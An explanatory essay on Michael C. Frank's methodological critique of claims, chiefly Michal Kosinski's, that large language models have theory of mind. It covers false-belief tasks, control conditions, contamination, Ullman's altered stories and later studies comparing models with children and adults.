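# Michael C. Frank on claims that large language models have theory of mind

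## What did Kosinski claim in 2023, and how did Frank enter the debate?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and use them to predict their behaviour. It usually develops at around the age of four or five (Gilson, 2023, *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*). In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, reported that some large language models had begun to pass the standard tests for it. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and nobody had designed these models to understand other minds. That spring Michael C. Frank, a developmental psychologist also at Stanford, argued that many of the tests behind such claims were deeply flawed and described what better tests would need.

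### The two false-belief tasks

Researchers usually test theory of mind in children with the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. The belief has to be false because if it were true, a child could answer correctly just by reporting the facts, without keeping track of what the character knows. When the belief is false, reporting the facts gives the wrong answer.

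Kosinski used two kinds of task. The first is the unexpected contents task, which Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer developed in the 1980s. Psychologists often call it the Smarties task, after the sweets. Suppose a child looks into a tin with a picture of biscuits on the lid and finds buttons. A researcher then asks the child what Tom, who sees the tin but has never opened it, thinks is inside. The correct answer is "biscuits", even though the child knows the tin contains buttons.

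The second kind is the unexpected transfer task. Maya puts her scarf in a drawer and goes out to the garden. While she is away, her brother moves the scarf to the cupboard. When Maya comes back for her scarf, where will she look first? The right answer is the drawer. A child who says "the cupboard" has reported where the scarf is without considering what Maya could have known. The best-known version has two girls, Sally and Anne, and a marble. According to an article in Discover, researchers first used that version in 1985, with autistic children.

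### The preprint and its scores

Kosinski told Gilson that he had earlier given twenty variations of the Smarties task to several of OpenAI's early GPT models, but they did poorly, so he put the project on hold. In January 2023 he tried again with newer models, and "suddenly" the answers were right. He posted the results as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, and revised it as new models appeared.

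The models might have seen the published stories in their training text, so for *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write new ones, twenty of each kind. After each story, the model had to complete three unfinished sentences, each without access to the earlier ones. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. One sentence was about what the bag really contained, and another was about what Sam believed it contained. The third described Sam as delighted with her find and stopped just before naming the food she loves. It avoided the word "believes" because mentioning a belief may suggest that the belief is wrong. GPT-3.5, the newest model in the February version, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next word in the belief sentence and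 82% in the indirect one.

Kosinski ran every story a second time with the two key words swapped, so that the bag held chocolate and the label said popcorn. He counted a task as solved only if the model got all six answers right, which a model picking at random between the two words would do about once in 64 attempts. He also shuffled the words of two of the stories 10,000 times each to test whether word counts alone could produce the right answers. GPT-3.5 gave the correct pattern of three answers for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled transfer stories, while random guessing would do so for 12.5%. The model's correct answers to the original stories therefore depended on word order as well as on which words appeared.

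Sam is mistaken in both versions when the words are exchanged, so a model that always names whatever is on the label would pass both without tracking what Sam believes. Kosinski checked for this in his two worked examples. In a story about two men who move a cat between a basket and a box, he added a step in which one man moves the cat to the box while the other watches. The probability GPT-3.5 gave to the watcher looking in the basket dropped to 10%, as it should. In the popcorn story, the model's prediction switched from chocolate to popcorn once Sam had opened the bag. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two of the forty stories. Kosinski added matched true-belief controls for every story only in the redesigned study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024).

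The February version covered nine models: GPT-1, GPT-2, six members of the GPT-3 family, and Bloom, an open-access model about the size of GPT-3. In March Kosinski added GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Several of the other numbers also changed.

| Model | Version of 10 February 2023 | Version of 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First edition of the largest GPT-3 | about 30%, below five-year-olds | about 40%, like children of three and a half |
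| GPT-3 of January 2022 | 70%, like seven-year-olds | 70%, like six-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5 of November 2022 | 93%, like nine-year-olds | 90%, like seven-year-olds |
| GPT-4 of March 2023 | not yet released | 95%, better than seven-year-olds |

The 93% is a rounded average. In February, GPT-3.5 solved all the transfer tasks and 85% of the contents tasks, and Kosinski gives the total as 93% in one place and 92% in another. By March, GPT-3.5's transfer score was 95%. GPT-4 solved all the transfer tasks and 90% of the contents tasks.

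The children's ages are the least reliable part of the table. The January 2022 model scored 70% in both the February and March comparisons, but its score matched that of seven-year-olds in February and six-year-olds in March. A score of 43% matched five-year-olds in February and children of three and a half in March.

The two versions compared the same models with different groups of children. A description such as "the level of a nine-year-old" therefore depends as much on which children a researcher picks for comparison as on the model. Kosinski argued that the comparison, if anything, put the models at a disadvantage, since children get puppets and pictures, and often a yes-or-no question, while the models had only text and an open-ended sentence to finish.

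### From scores to a conclusion

Kosinski concluded that an ability like theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. One reason was that larger and newer models scored higher. Another was that nobody appeared to have built the ability in, or to know how to. He also argued that human language is full of descriptions of what people believe, want and suspect, so a program that learns to continue human text would do better if it could distinguish those states. Finally, he pointed out that theory of mind and language ability go together in children, and that people who grow up with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late.

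The rise in scores is weaker evidence for theory of mind than it may seem, because larger and newer models would also be better at picking up any other pattern that gives the right answers. Kosinski himself raised the possibility that GPT-3.5 had solved the stories through some unknown regularity in language, without theory of mind. In that case, he argued, psychologists would have to re-examine decades of their own research, since children might be passing in the same way. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as controversial the argument that either theory of mind has emerged in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it in people.

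Much of this caution did not reach the public. In *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?*, a New York Times article of 27 March, Whang (2023) summarised the conclusion as machines having theory of mind, but also covered the sceptics at length. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who was among the first to study theory of mind, said that her field would never accept a claim about young children based on anecdotes, and she considered much of the talk about ChatGPT anecdotal. Tomer Ullman of Harvard had already shown that small changes to the stories could reverse the models' answers. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, had given models more than 1,000 theory-of-mind tests, and the best models passed only about 70% of them. He added that even 95% would not convince him.

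Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University suggested that GPT had been trained on articles about these tests and might have memorised the answers. Kosinski replied, in Gilson's account, that he had customised his tests so that the models would not have encountered them. Microsoft researchers who ran similar tests on GPT-4 reached a conclusion like Kosinski's, crediting the model with a very advanced level of theory of mind.

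### Frank's threads and comments

Frank came to the debate from research on how children learn language. He wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on early word learning and co-authored a book on Wordbank, an open collection of data on young children's vocabulary. He has also spent years working on psychology's research methods, through the textbook *Experimentology* and ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same infant study together.

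Frank first commented on Twitter on 4 April 2023, eight days after the New York Times article. People were testing language models for "theory of mind, causality, syllogistic reasoning, etc.", Frank (2023) wrote, and many of these evaluations, perhaps most, were deeply flawed. He proposed some principles from experimental psychology to fix them, including using several test items for each ability and a control condition. He wanted ground rules for anyone claiming that a model has or lacks a cognitive capacity, such as theory of mind, and said he was making no such claim himself.

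Frank posted two more threads that month. In the first, on 10 April, he asked what it means for a language model to "have" an ability, and remarked that developmental psychologists had been arguing about such questions for decades. Gopnik recommended that thread a few days later and said her own group was already working along those lines. In the second, on 19 April, Frank asked whether a language model can serve as a "cognitive model", a scientific object that helps researchers reason about how complex behaviour and abstract representations arise in the human mind. He answered emphatically that it can, under certain conditions.

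The same year, Frank and three colleagues published a study that used a language model's word predictions to help explain when children learn particular words, in five languages. In April he objected to a way of arguing from test scores, not to the models themselves.

Frank published both lines of thought in journals in 2023. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, a short comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Frank (2023) granted that the models show remarkable capacities but found it unclear what abstractions lie behind their behaviour. He proposed that methods from developmental psychology, alongside the usual computational ones, could help researchers find out. In the second comment, *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Frank (2023) took up the question of 19 April. He added that the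 models may be valuable for studying how language and reasoning emerge if their makers open them to researchers.

### Whom Frank was answering

In the thread of 4 April, Frank does not name Kosinski or any other researcher who had claimed theory of mind for a model. The ten references in *Baby steps* include Ullman's paper on altered stories but not Kosinski's preprint, and Kosinski is also missing from the ten references in the second comment. Frank may still have been replying to Kosinski. The dates fit, theory of mind comes first in Frank's list of abilities, and he uses the false-belief task as his example when explaining what a control condition is for.

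Frank was criticizing a whole class of claims, and some of his complaints apply less to Kosinski's than to others. For instance, he was exasperated by claims that rest on a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer, whereas Kosinski used forty stories, each in two versions, and published them all along with the models' responses. But Frank's demand for a control condition applies directly to the 2023 preprint, which had a gap there because nearly all the characters in its stories were mistaken nearly all the time.

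Frank returned to the subject a year later with Jennifer Hu, a cognitive scientist then at Harvard. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) opens with the example of a young child's theory of mind, which researchers can only infer from the child's answers to questions. Hu and Frank's experiments tested models on other abilities, such as analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. Readers have to infer Frank's verdict on Kosinski's forty stories from his general rules.

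## What did Frank say a sound test must include?

In his thread of 4 April 2023, Frank set out four requirements for anyone who claims that a language model has or lacks an ability such as theory of mind. Researchers should use many questions and collect many answers to each. They should try a range of prompts and argue that their task measures the ability in question. They also need a control condition, a version of the test that doesn't require that ability but is otherwise the same. After reading the replies, Frank added that the questions should be absent from the model's training data and that researchers should vary whatever model settings they can access.

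### The model as a "non-human subject"

Frank borrowed from experimental psychology because nobody could reproduce a test of ChatGPT exactly. Users could not return to a fixed version of the model or set the random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. Psychologists have much the same problem with people, so Frank concluded that researchers have to treat chatbots as "non-human subjects".

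In this analogy, a generation (one answer from a model to one prompt) corresponds to one measurement of one person. The prompt sets up the task, and the question is the test item. Frank wrote that it would be "super weird" to stop someone in the street, ask them a question about graph colouring (a standard problem in computer science) and then tweet that people can or cannot solve such problems.

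Reproducibility is less of a concern for models that researchers can download and rerun with the same seed. The other requirements still apply to these models, because a model that always gives the same answer to a story may be responding to a quirk of that story.

### How many stories, and how many answers?

Frank said a sound test must include at least dozens of items and dozens of generations. He argued that with only a few items, a researcher cannot tell whether the answers reflect the ability being tested or the peculiarities of those items.

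An experiment from the same month shows how large this problem can be. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, gave four OpenAI models 16 stories about people's mental states and ran each story 20 times. One of the models was davinci-003, which Kosinski's preprint called GPT-3.5. With a plain prompt, it scored about 63%, and all of its errors came from six stories that it failed on every run. GPT-4 scored about 79%, and nearly all of its errors came from four stories.

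A researcher who had tested davinci-003 on just one of those stories could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one, and repeating the story would only have made the result look more reliable. More stories would have helped much more than more runs. That difference might change at other temperatures, since Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey used a fairly low one, 0.4. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and a model's answers vary less when it is low. This is one reason to vary the temperature, as Frank suggested in his second addition.

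### The prompt and the task

Frank's second requirement comes from work with children, who often pass or fail depending on how a researcher frames the task. They may also respond to unintended features of the task. Language models are sensitive to framing too, and Frank asked why people were still drawing conclusions about the models' abilities from a single prompt.

In Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the original ChatGPT model, got about 50% of the belief questions right with a plain prompt and 91% right when the prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. Many of its errors with the plain prompt were replies that the story did not give enough information, so that prompt had partly measured the model's caution. For davinci-003 and GPT-4, examples that had nothing to do with beliefs also improved the answers to stories they had failed,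 which suggests that the worked examples did not help only by teaching the models how to reason about beliefs.

Frank and his colleagues found the same sensitivity to prompts in *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which compared models that process both images and text with children aged 5 to 12. On the theory-of-mind stories, one small model scored from 40.5% to 59.5% depending on the prompt. The group tried many prompts before choosing a simple one for all the models, shuffled the answer options, and ran each item at least ten times. Ten is fewer than the dozens Frank had asked for in 2023, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that more precise estimates would take a lot of computing.

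The third requirement is about what the task measures. Theory of mind is a construct, the general ability a researcher wants to measure. A false-belief story is one operationalisation of it, a particular task that stands in for the ability. Frank complained that many studies of language models never explain why their task is a good choice. If the task does not measure the construct, a high score is not evidence of theory of mind, however many stories and prompts the researcher used.

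### The false-photograph control

Frank thought a good control condition was essential but hard to find. His example was the false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik designed for children. Like a belief, a photograph can be out of date, but it doesn't involve a mind.

Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, give a matched pair of stories from earlier brain-imaging research. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall. The question is where she will look for it, and the answer is the lake. In the photograph story, Julia photographs the van in front of a pond, and the van then moves to the market place. The question is where the van is in the picture, and the answer is by the pond. Both stories require the reader to keep the old location in mind while knowing the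 new one, but only the belief story requires working out what Julia thinks.

If a model fails both stories, its trouble may have nothing to do with minds. Three-year-olds show this pattern. *Reading Minds versus Following Rules* (Saxe, Schulz and Jiang, 2006) reports that young children who fail the false-belief task also fail closely matched photograph tasks. Part of their difficulty seems to be setting aside what they know to be true now.

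Passing the photograph story but failing the belief story is better evidence that a model has a problem with mental states. Children with autism often show this pattern, as do deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. A model that passes only the belief story may handle beliefs especially well, or it may have seen many more stories like Sally and Anne's than stories about old photographs.

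Passing both the false-belief story and the photograph story is the hardest result to interpret. The model may be tracking Julia's belief, but it would also pass both by always naming the first place in the story. A true-belief control, a closely matched story in which the character's belief is correct, can expose this shortcut. If Julia watches the van turn off, the right answer changes to the town hall. A good study would include both controls, using the photograph story mainly to explain a failure and the true-belief story to check a pass.

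### How good a control is the photograph?

Frank wrote only that researchers argue the photograph task is similar in everything except mental states. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a review of brain-imaging research, counted 15 studies that compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Researchers have also begun to use the comparison to look for the parts of language models that matter for theory of mind. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) used ten stories of each kind. One of the control stories in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) replaces the photograph with an outdated printed bus timetable.

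Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey ran 16 photograph stories alongside their belief stories. People found the two kinds equally easy, scoring 86% on photographs and 87% on beliefs. With a plain prompt, each newer model did better than the last on the photograph stories, but on the belief stories davinci-003 did worse than its predecessor, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse still.

Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey were not convinced that this was a specific weakness with mental states, because many of the photograph questions required less inference beyond the text. When they tried stories that required inference but did not involve anyone's beliefs, their preliminary results resembled those for the belief stories. The weakness may therefore have been in inference generally, and two sets of stories that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

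Another problem is that an old photograph is not false, as Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks ...*. It correctly shows how things were, whereas Julia's belief is wrong about how things are now. Children learn to pass both tasks at about the same age, but success on one is not reliably correlated with success on the other.

A misleading sign is a closer match than Frank's photograph and would probably make a better control for a language model. In that version of Julia's story, the ice cream seller's sign points to the lake, but the van goes to the town hall and nobody changes the sign. Schidelko and colleagues tested 88 children aged three to six on similar sign stories and found a correlation of 0.46 with performance on false-belief stories.

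### Kosinski's redesigned study

Kosinski revised his 2023 preprint considerably before it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2024. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* again used 40 tasks, but each now had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of each of these four stories. In the controls for the popcorn task, for example, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag really contains. Each of the eight stories came with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

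GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Davinci-003 solved 20%, down from 93% in the first version of the preprint. Davinci-003's two scores are not directly comparable, because the earlier rule required only six correct answers per task instead of 16. If a model's errors are independent and it answers a share *p* of the prompts correctly, it will solve a share *p*¹⁶ of the tasks. On that assumption, solving 20% of the tasks means answering about 90% of the prompts correctly, and solving 75% means answering about 98% correctly. The old score of 93% corresponds to about 99% of prompts. A model with that accuracy would solve about 82% of the tasks under the 16-prompt rule, so the longer list explains part, but not most, of the drop.

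Kosinski also reports the drop in two steps, starting from the 90% in the later preprint. Rewriting the stories to remove unintended clues lowered davinci-003's score to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%. The first step is clearly a loss of accuracy, since the 60% is based on just four answers per task.

The second step, davinci-003's fall from 60% to 20%, is harder to interpret. Kosinski presents it as what one would expect if older models had relied on superficial patterns. But a model that solves 60% of tasks with four prompts would solve only about 13% with 16, if the new prompts were equally hard and its errors were independent. Davinci-003 did slightly better than that, so the fall does not by itself show that the controls exposed a shortcut.

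In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that always answers the factual question correctly and always assumes that Sam believes the label would get 12 of the 16 popcorn prompts right. It would never solve the task, because it would fail whenever Sam knows the label is wrong. A second model might miss one prompt in every task, with no pattern to its errors. Both would score zero, although only the first has a systematic problem with beliefs. Separate scores for each kind of story would distinguish them.

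| What Frank asked for | Kosinski's 2024 study |
|---|---|
| Dozens of items | Yes: 40 tasks with eight stories each |
| Dozens of generations per item | In the worked examples, which used 1,000 generations per prompt; the main scores used temperature 0, where answers barely vary |
| A range of prompts | Partly: two kinds of task, but mostly the same unfinished sentences |
| An argued link between task and construct | Partly: the task's standing in human research, and a correlation of 0.98 between scores on the two kinds of task |
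| A control condition | True-belief controls throughout, but no matched stories without mental states |
| Items absent from the training data | New stories, though of a familiar type |
| Varied settings | Two temperatures, 0 and 1, the second only in the worked examples |

The worked examples show why repeated generations matter. In the control where Sam looks inside the bag, GPT-4 correctly continued with "popcorn" in 88.5% of the 1,000 generations and with "chocolate" in 11.5%. Kosinski reasonably treats this as a correct prediction, but a single answer would have hidden the errors. Kosinski suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, may explain the correlation of 0.98 between scores on the two kinds of task, but better general language skills would also raise scores on both.

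The biggest gap is the lack of a control without mental states. Kosinski's factual prompts do not mention beliefs, but they are about where the cat is now, so a model can answer them without tracking where it was before. He could have added a version in which someone photographs the cat in the basket before it moves to the box. This would be especially useful for the transfer tasks, of which GPT-4 solved only 60%, compared with 90% of the contents tasks. Without it, it is unclear whether GPT-4 had trouble with beliefs or with tracking the moves.

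Kosinski credits his reviewers for the new controls and says that published criticism, including Ullman's, helped him improve the methods. He does not cite Frank.

### The comparison with six-year-olds

Kosinski describes GPT-4's 75% as similar to the performance of six-year-olds. The figure for children comes from an analysis of 178 earlier studies of false-belief tasks, so children could count as passing without also passing the true-belief controls.

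That makes a large difference, because children who have learned to pass false-belief tasks often start failing true-belief ones. In Schidelko and colleagues' study, 27 of the 50 children who passed both false-belief stories failed at least one of two true-belief stories. The researchers think the question confuses the children, who see no reason to ask where Maxi will look for his chocolate if he saw it move, and may assume that they have missed something. Nearly all of them answered correctly when the story was about an accurate sign.

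Six-year-olds would therefore probably do much worse under Kosinski's rule than the comparison suggests, which would make GPT-4's result more impressive. But the same finding makes the models' failures harder to interpret. If an odd question can lead a child who understands beliefs to fail a true-belief control, a model might fail one for a similar reason.

### The 2025 letter in PNAS

In July 2025, Pang, Pang and colleagues published *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* in PNAS as a short response to Kosinski's article. They accepted that the controls ruled out some simple strategies but wanted researchers to test other explanations too. They argued that newer models had improved so suddenly that developers had probably trained or engineered them to solve theory-of-mind tasks. A model trained this way should attribute false beliefs to characters who don't have them, for example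 when a container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. They also asked for tasks with a radically different structure, since new names and objects in a familiar plot may not be enough. They did not rule out that models have theory of mind, but thought it premature to conclude that they do from isolated tasks.

The request for different kinds of tasks fits the aim of Frank's rules and goes further than his request for new items. The argument from sudden improvement is weaker. Kosinski's scoring rule may make progress look more abrupt than it was, since the jump from 20% to 75% of tasks solved could reflect a rise from about 90% to 98% of individual answers correct. Failure on the transparent-container story is also weaker evidence than Pang and colleagues suggest. Kosinski had already pointed out that a model might fail such a story because it does not understand transparency.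 A researcher could check this by asking the model whether the character can see the contents.

Six months before the letter, Kosinski responded to the more general objection that models only recognise patterns. He told Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, that human intelligence could also be described as pattern recognition. That may be true, but once Sam has looked inside the bag, a model that has learned to follow what Sam knows will give a different answer from one that has learned to repeat the label, even though both are recognising patterns.

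## Why do new and altered stories matter?

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model that has learned a story along with its answer can finish the story correctly without working out what anyone in it believes. The risk is considerable for false-belief stories because psychologists have published and discussed them since the 1980s. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included published collections of theory-of-mind tests.

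Frank asked for items that are absent from the training data. But a story can meet that condition and still be very familiar.

### Copies, relatives and the standard plot

In the simplest case, the story of Sally and Anne is in the training data word for word, and the model only has to reproduce the rest of it. Newly written stories solve this problem. Kosinski's stories date from August 2021, and *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* reports that the models had learned from data collected before September 2021.

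A closely related story has different names and objects but nearly the same sentences. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two such stories. In one, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine", and in the other, a hard drive full of audio files is labeled "video files". In both, someone who has never seen the object before reads the label. A model that had learned the answer to the beer story could solve the other one by swapping the words.

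The third possibility is that the model has learned only the standard plot and its usual answer. Someone puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the first person will look in the old place. A model that has learned this pattern can answer correctly even when every sentence in the story is new, but it can fail when the plot changes. Shapira and colleagues told ChatGPT that Natalie and Michal are in the same room, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move, although nothing in the story says that she left.

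Kosinski's new stories could not reveal this mistake in 2023, because the usual answer was also the right one. He later argued that some exposure to similar stories is inevitable and even central to his case that theory of mind may emerge from learning human language. That is a fair point about how a model might acquire the ability, but to tell whether the model has learned about beliefs or only about the plot, a researcher has to change the story so that the usual answer is wrong.

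Contamination is difficult to measure directly because developers rarely publish their training data. Shapira and colleagues tried to measure it with SocialIQa, a set of questions about social situations that also has a secret version. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did about equally well on both versions, which the group considered inconclusive. Exposure to test data also does not guarantee a good score. OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, but GPT-4 scored only 43% on a BIG-bench test about who knows or thinks what. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

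### Ullman's eight stories

The best-known altered stories are in Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman posted the paper on 16 February 2023, after Kosinski's version of 10 February, and last revised it on 14 March. He took two of Kosinski's stories and altered each in four ways. One is about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

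Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which had the best score in Kosinski's February version, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next word. Each story had one question about what the character believes and a less direct one about what food Sam loves or where the character will look for the cat.

| Alteration | Expected answer | Belief question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% | popcorn, 58% |
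| Sam cannot read | no reason to say "chocolate" | chocolate, 98% | chocolate, 78% |
| A friend tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | popcorn | chocolate, 97% | chocolate, 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% | chocolate, 63% |
| The cat goes from a glass chest to a transparent box | box | chest, 94% | chest, 90% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | box | basket, 97% | basket, 74% |
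| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | box | basket, 97% | basket, 94% |
| The questions are about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% | basket, 54% |

GPT-3.5 got 15 of the 16 answers wrong. The exception was the food question about the transparent bag, but an earlier version of the paper had reported a failure there too. Ullman traced that failure to an extra space before one of the sentences, which changed the model's preferred answer from popcorn to chocolate.

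Each variation keeps most of the original words and plot, but the character now knows the truth, or at least has no reason to believe the label. A model that follows what the character knows should change its answer, while one that follows the plot will repeat the old answer. The questions about Mark are the cleanest test because they need no glass containers or phone calls. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look for it there.

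In Kosinski's preprint, GPT-3.5's answer changed correctly once Sam had opened the bag, but the model did not follow the plot every time. It seems to have responded to some signs that a character knows the truth and missed others.

### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but the failure suggests that it has memorised answers instead of learning a general method. Ullman also recommended starting by assuming that a model does not have theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

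The analogy works if someone who has the ability would find the altered question easy, yet many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Ullman thought his alterations relied on principles that children already understand, but he did not test the eight stories on people.

This was also a small test by the rules Frank set out in his thread of 4 April 2023. Frank asked for dozens of items, but Ullman tested one model on eight stories based on two plots. Ullman mentions trying other cases but doesn't list them, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the paper. Some of the wording is awkward. In the phone-call story, John believes that Mark will move the cat, but the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The lack of repeated generations matters less because the probabilities show how often the model would give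 each answer.

These limits would be serious if Ullman had been estimating how often GPT-3.5 fails, but he was asking whether it succeeded by tracking characters' beliefs. A few clear failures are useful evidence on that question.

In *Baby steps*, which cites Ullman's paper, Frank says it is unclear what abstractions lie behind the models' behaviour. Ullman's results fit that remark. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered Kosinski's popcorn and cat stories, but whatever produced those answers did not carry over to a version of the popcorn story in which the bag was transparent.

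### Kosinski's reply

In the revised versions of his study, Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight stories that the model failed. He compared tasks a model cannot solve to white swans and tasks it can solve to black ones. Finding a few white swans does not prove that there are no black ones, and it does not show the proportion of each. More generally, he argued that no experiment can prove that a model lacks theory of mind.

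He also pointed out that people and models can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it measures. Underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test question because they did not know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might have failed the stories with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency.

The point about proportions is correct, but it does not address Ullman's multiplication example, which is about how the machine gets its answers. The point about transparency is stronger, but it covers only two of the eight stories and cannot explain why the model said that Mark would think the cat was in the basket.

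Kosinski's true-belief controls were a better response than the swans. The one with Sam's cousin closely resembles Ullman's story about the friend, and GPT-4 continued it correctly in 99.6% of 1,000 generations. Kosinski also improved the phone call about the cat. Mark now calls after moving it, and Kosinski removed the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened. GPT-4 got this right every time. But none of the controls used transparent containers or put the cat on top of a container, and GPT-4 did worst on these alterations in a larger study.

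### Larger tests of the same alterations

In that study, Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories wherever they fitted. One researcher wrote the new versions and another checked them. The set had 183 items, 73 of them about a moved object, and they gave it to several GPT models as multiple-choice questions at temperature 0.

GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or when the object was on a container instead of inside one.

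An older model, davinci-002, had done much better on some of these alterations, scoring 93.8% on questions about the mover, 71.4% on the "on" stories and 66.7% on the transparent ones. It did not necessarily understand more, because the right answer to these altered stories is the object's real location. A model that always gives that location will pass them and fail the originals. The newer models may have learned the standard plot so well that they applied it to stories it did not fit. Shapira and colleagues suggest a related explanation. People rarely write down stories in which nothing surprising happens, so a model trained on their writing may be more likely to give the surprising ending.

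Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models fail when a transparent container has a misleading label. They ran 14 stories 20 times each, adding a few words at a time. GPT-4 started at about 20% correct, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Explaining that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she also recognises what is inside raised it to 90%.

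This counts somewhat against Kosinski's explanation, since spelling out what "transparent" means did not help. GPT-4 mainly had trouble inferring what the character knows from what she looks at, and Pi and colleagues argue that this step is a crucial part of theory of mind. Their most successful addition nearly gives away the answer, but GPT-4 could at least use the information when given it. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 54% with the same addition.

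The most important follow-up, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on a range of theory-of-mind tests. Each model took the tests in 15 separate sessions. On false beliefs, the models and the people scored at or near the maximum, both on published stories and on new ones written to the same logic. Memorising the published stories therefore cannot explain the models' scores on the new ones, but having learned the standard plot still could.

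The group then tried Ullman's kinds of alteration. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but 757 people also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or overlooked physical facts such as transparency. Either way, the result weakens Ullman's case for giving failures extra weight, at least for the alterations that people also fail, because treating those failures as proof that a model lacks theory of mind would also imply that many adults lack it.

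### Do newer models still fail?

Some later studies used new stories but not altered ones. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared five models with adults on a test they wrote by hand about chains of mental states, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near the adult level overall, and GPT-4 did better than adults on chains of six mental states. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could handle more than the simplest false-belief story, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a misleading plot.

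In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, whereas in an earlier study, adults' own knowledge of the true location had influenced their estimates. The experimenters varied the names, colours and objects, but the character was always mistaken, so a model that simply followed the standard plot would also have scored perfectly.

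In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) included questions about true beliefs. They tested several reasoning models on 600 questions from reworded stories of the Sally and Anne type. Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before answering, and some of the models tested have a setting for how much they reason.

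| Model and reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

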